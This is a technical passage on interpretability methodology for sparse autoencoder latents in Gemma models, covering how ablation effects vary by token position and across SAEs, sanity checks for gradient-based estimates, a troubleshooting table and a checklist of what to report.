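A latent usually fires at many tokens, and the effect of ablating it can vary greatly between them. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, examined the common practice of ablating a latent at the token where it fires most strongly. He removed single latents from the residual stream of Gemma models and measured how much the models' next-token probabilities changed.

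One experiment used six SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting values and measured the effects of 200 latents at up to six positions each. Differences between positions for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the effects, and differences between latents accounted for 16.9%. The token's place in the text, the latent's activation there and the rank of that activation together explained only 0.5% of the variation between positions. The token where a latent activates most strongly is therefore not a reliable place to find its largest effect.

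The token where a latent fires most strongly also depends on the SAE. Noël matched latents with similar decoder directions across six public Gemma Scope SAEs. Matched latents fired most strongly at the same token in only 30 to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. Two researchers who ablate essentially the same latent from different SAEs will therefore often ablate it at different tokens, and may wrongly attribute the difference in effect to the SAEs.

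This happened in an earlier version of the study, which concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent. Noël withdrew the conclusion after measuring all six SAEs at shared positions. On the same latents, the share of variance due to SAEs disagreeing about particular latents fell from 7.6% to a level indistinguishable from zero on Gemma-2-2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% on Gemma-3-1B. Using shared positions excludes latents that never fire at the same token in all six SAEs, and both models belong to one family, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

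A researcher checking a ranking can mistakenly compare two different interventions. If the estimate sums over all positions but the exact ablation covers only the strongest one, the two can disagree even when every gradient is accurate. To avoid this, the researcher should either ablate at every position or compare each single-position ablation with the estimate for that position.

Noël also recommends dividing each effect by the size of the change to the activation vector. This reversed the result of one comparison between rarely firing trained latents and latents from a random dictionary. The trained latents had raw effects about a third smaller, but their effects per unit of change were about 70% larger. Dividing makes sense for comparing how sensitive the model is to different directions, but it would be a mistake when ranking latents by ablation effect, because the size of the change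 is part of what the ablation does.

### Symptoms, causes and next steps

A latent is worth ablating exactly if its slope changes sign between the original and reference values. Checking this takes little extra computation. When the reference values come from a contrasting prompt, one more backward pass, on that prompt, gives the slope of every latent at those values. For zero ablation, the check takes one extra pass per layer, with all of that layer's latents set to zero.

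Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides by the estimate, so near-zero estimates need separate treatment. For these, they advise looking at the absolute size of the possible error, and their procedure automatically flags any unit with an estimate of exactly zero. If a latent is active, an exact ablation shows whether its effect is really near zero.

Another useful test is to reduce the latent's activation by 10%. The metric should change by about a tenth of the estimate for the full ablation. If it doesn't, the most likely explanation is an error in the code, since Guo and colleagues found nearly perfect agreement for very small changes.

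| Symptom | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Near-zero gradient on a strongly active latent | The latent has no effect, a later operation is saturated, paths cancel, or another latent is redundant with it | Ablate it exactly; if little changes, ablate it together with latents that respond to similar text |
| Opposite slopes at the two ends of the path | The metric rises and then falls, or the reverse | Ignore the estimate's sign and ablate exactly |
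| One-pass and path estimates disagree | Curvature, or interactions between latents that move together | Ablate the latent alone; a match with the one-pass estimate points to interactions, and a match with the path estimate points to curvature |
| Large estimate but almost no exact effect | The ablation crosses a threshold early, or later layers compensate | Ablate in several steps and see where the metric stops following the slope |
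| A 10% reduction doesn't match a tenth of the estimate | The positions, reference values or metrics differ, or the code recomputes the error term | Fix the code before interpreting any estimate |
| The slope is zero for every latent | The error term has no stop-gradient | Compute the slopes from the original model's gradient and the decoder directions |
| Errors in a random sample mostly have the same sign | A shared offset | Shift the unmeasured estimates by the median error, separately for each layer |
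| Misses cluster in one group of latents | The approximation fails at those layers or for changes of that size | Ablate the whole group exactly |

### What to report

A reader can judge a ranking of latents if the researcher states:

- the model, the SAEs and their selection rule
- the metric, the reference value, the token positions and the treatment of the error term
- the run or path on which she took the gradients, and how she combined prompts and positions
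- the number of active latents, the number she ablated from the top of the ranking, and the number she sampled from the rest
- the groups she sampled from, with their sizes and weights
- the threshold for a miss, the number of misses found and the upper bound, as a number of latents as well as a percentage
- the errors of the estimates in the random sample, separately from those at the top of the ranking
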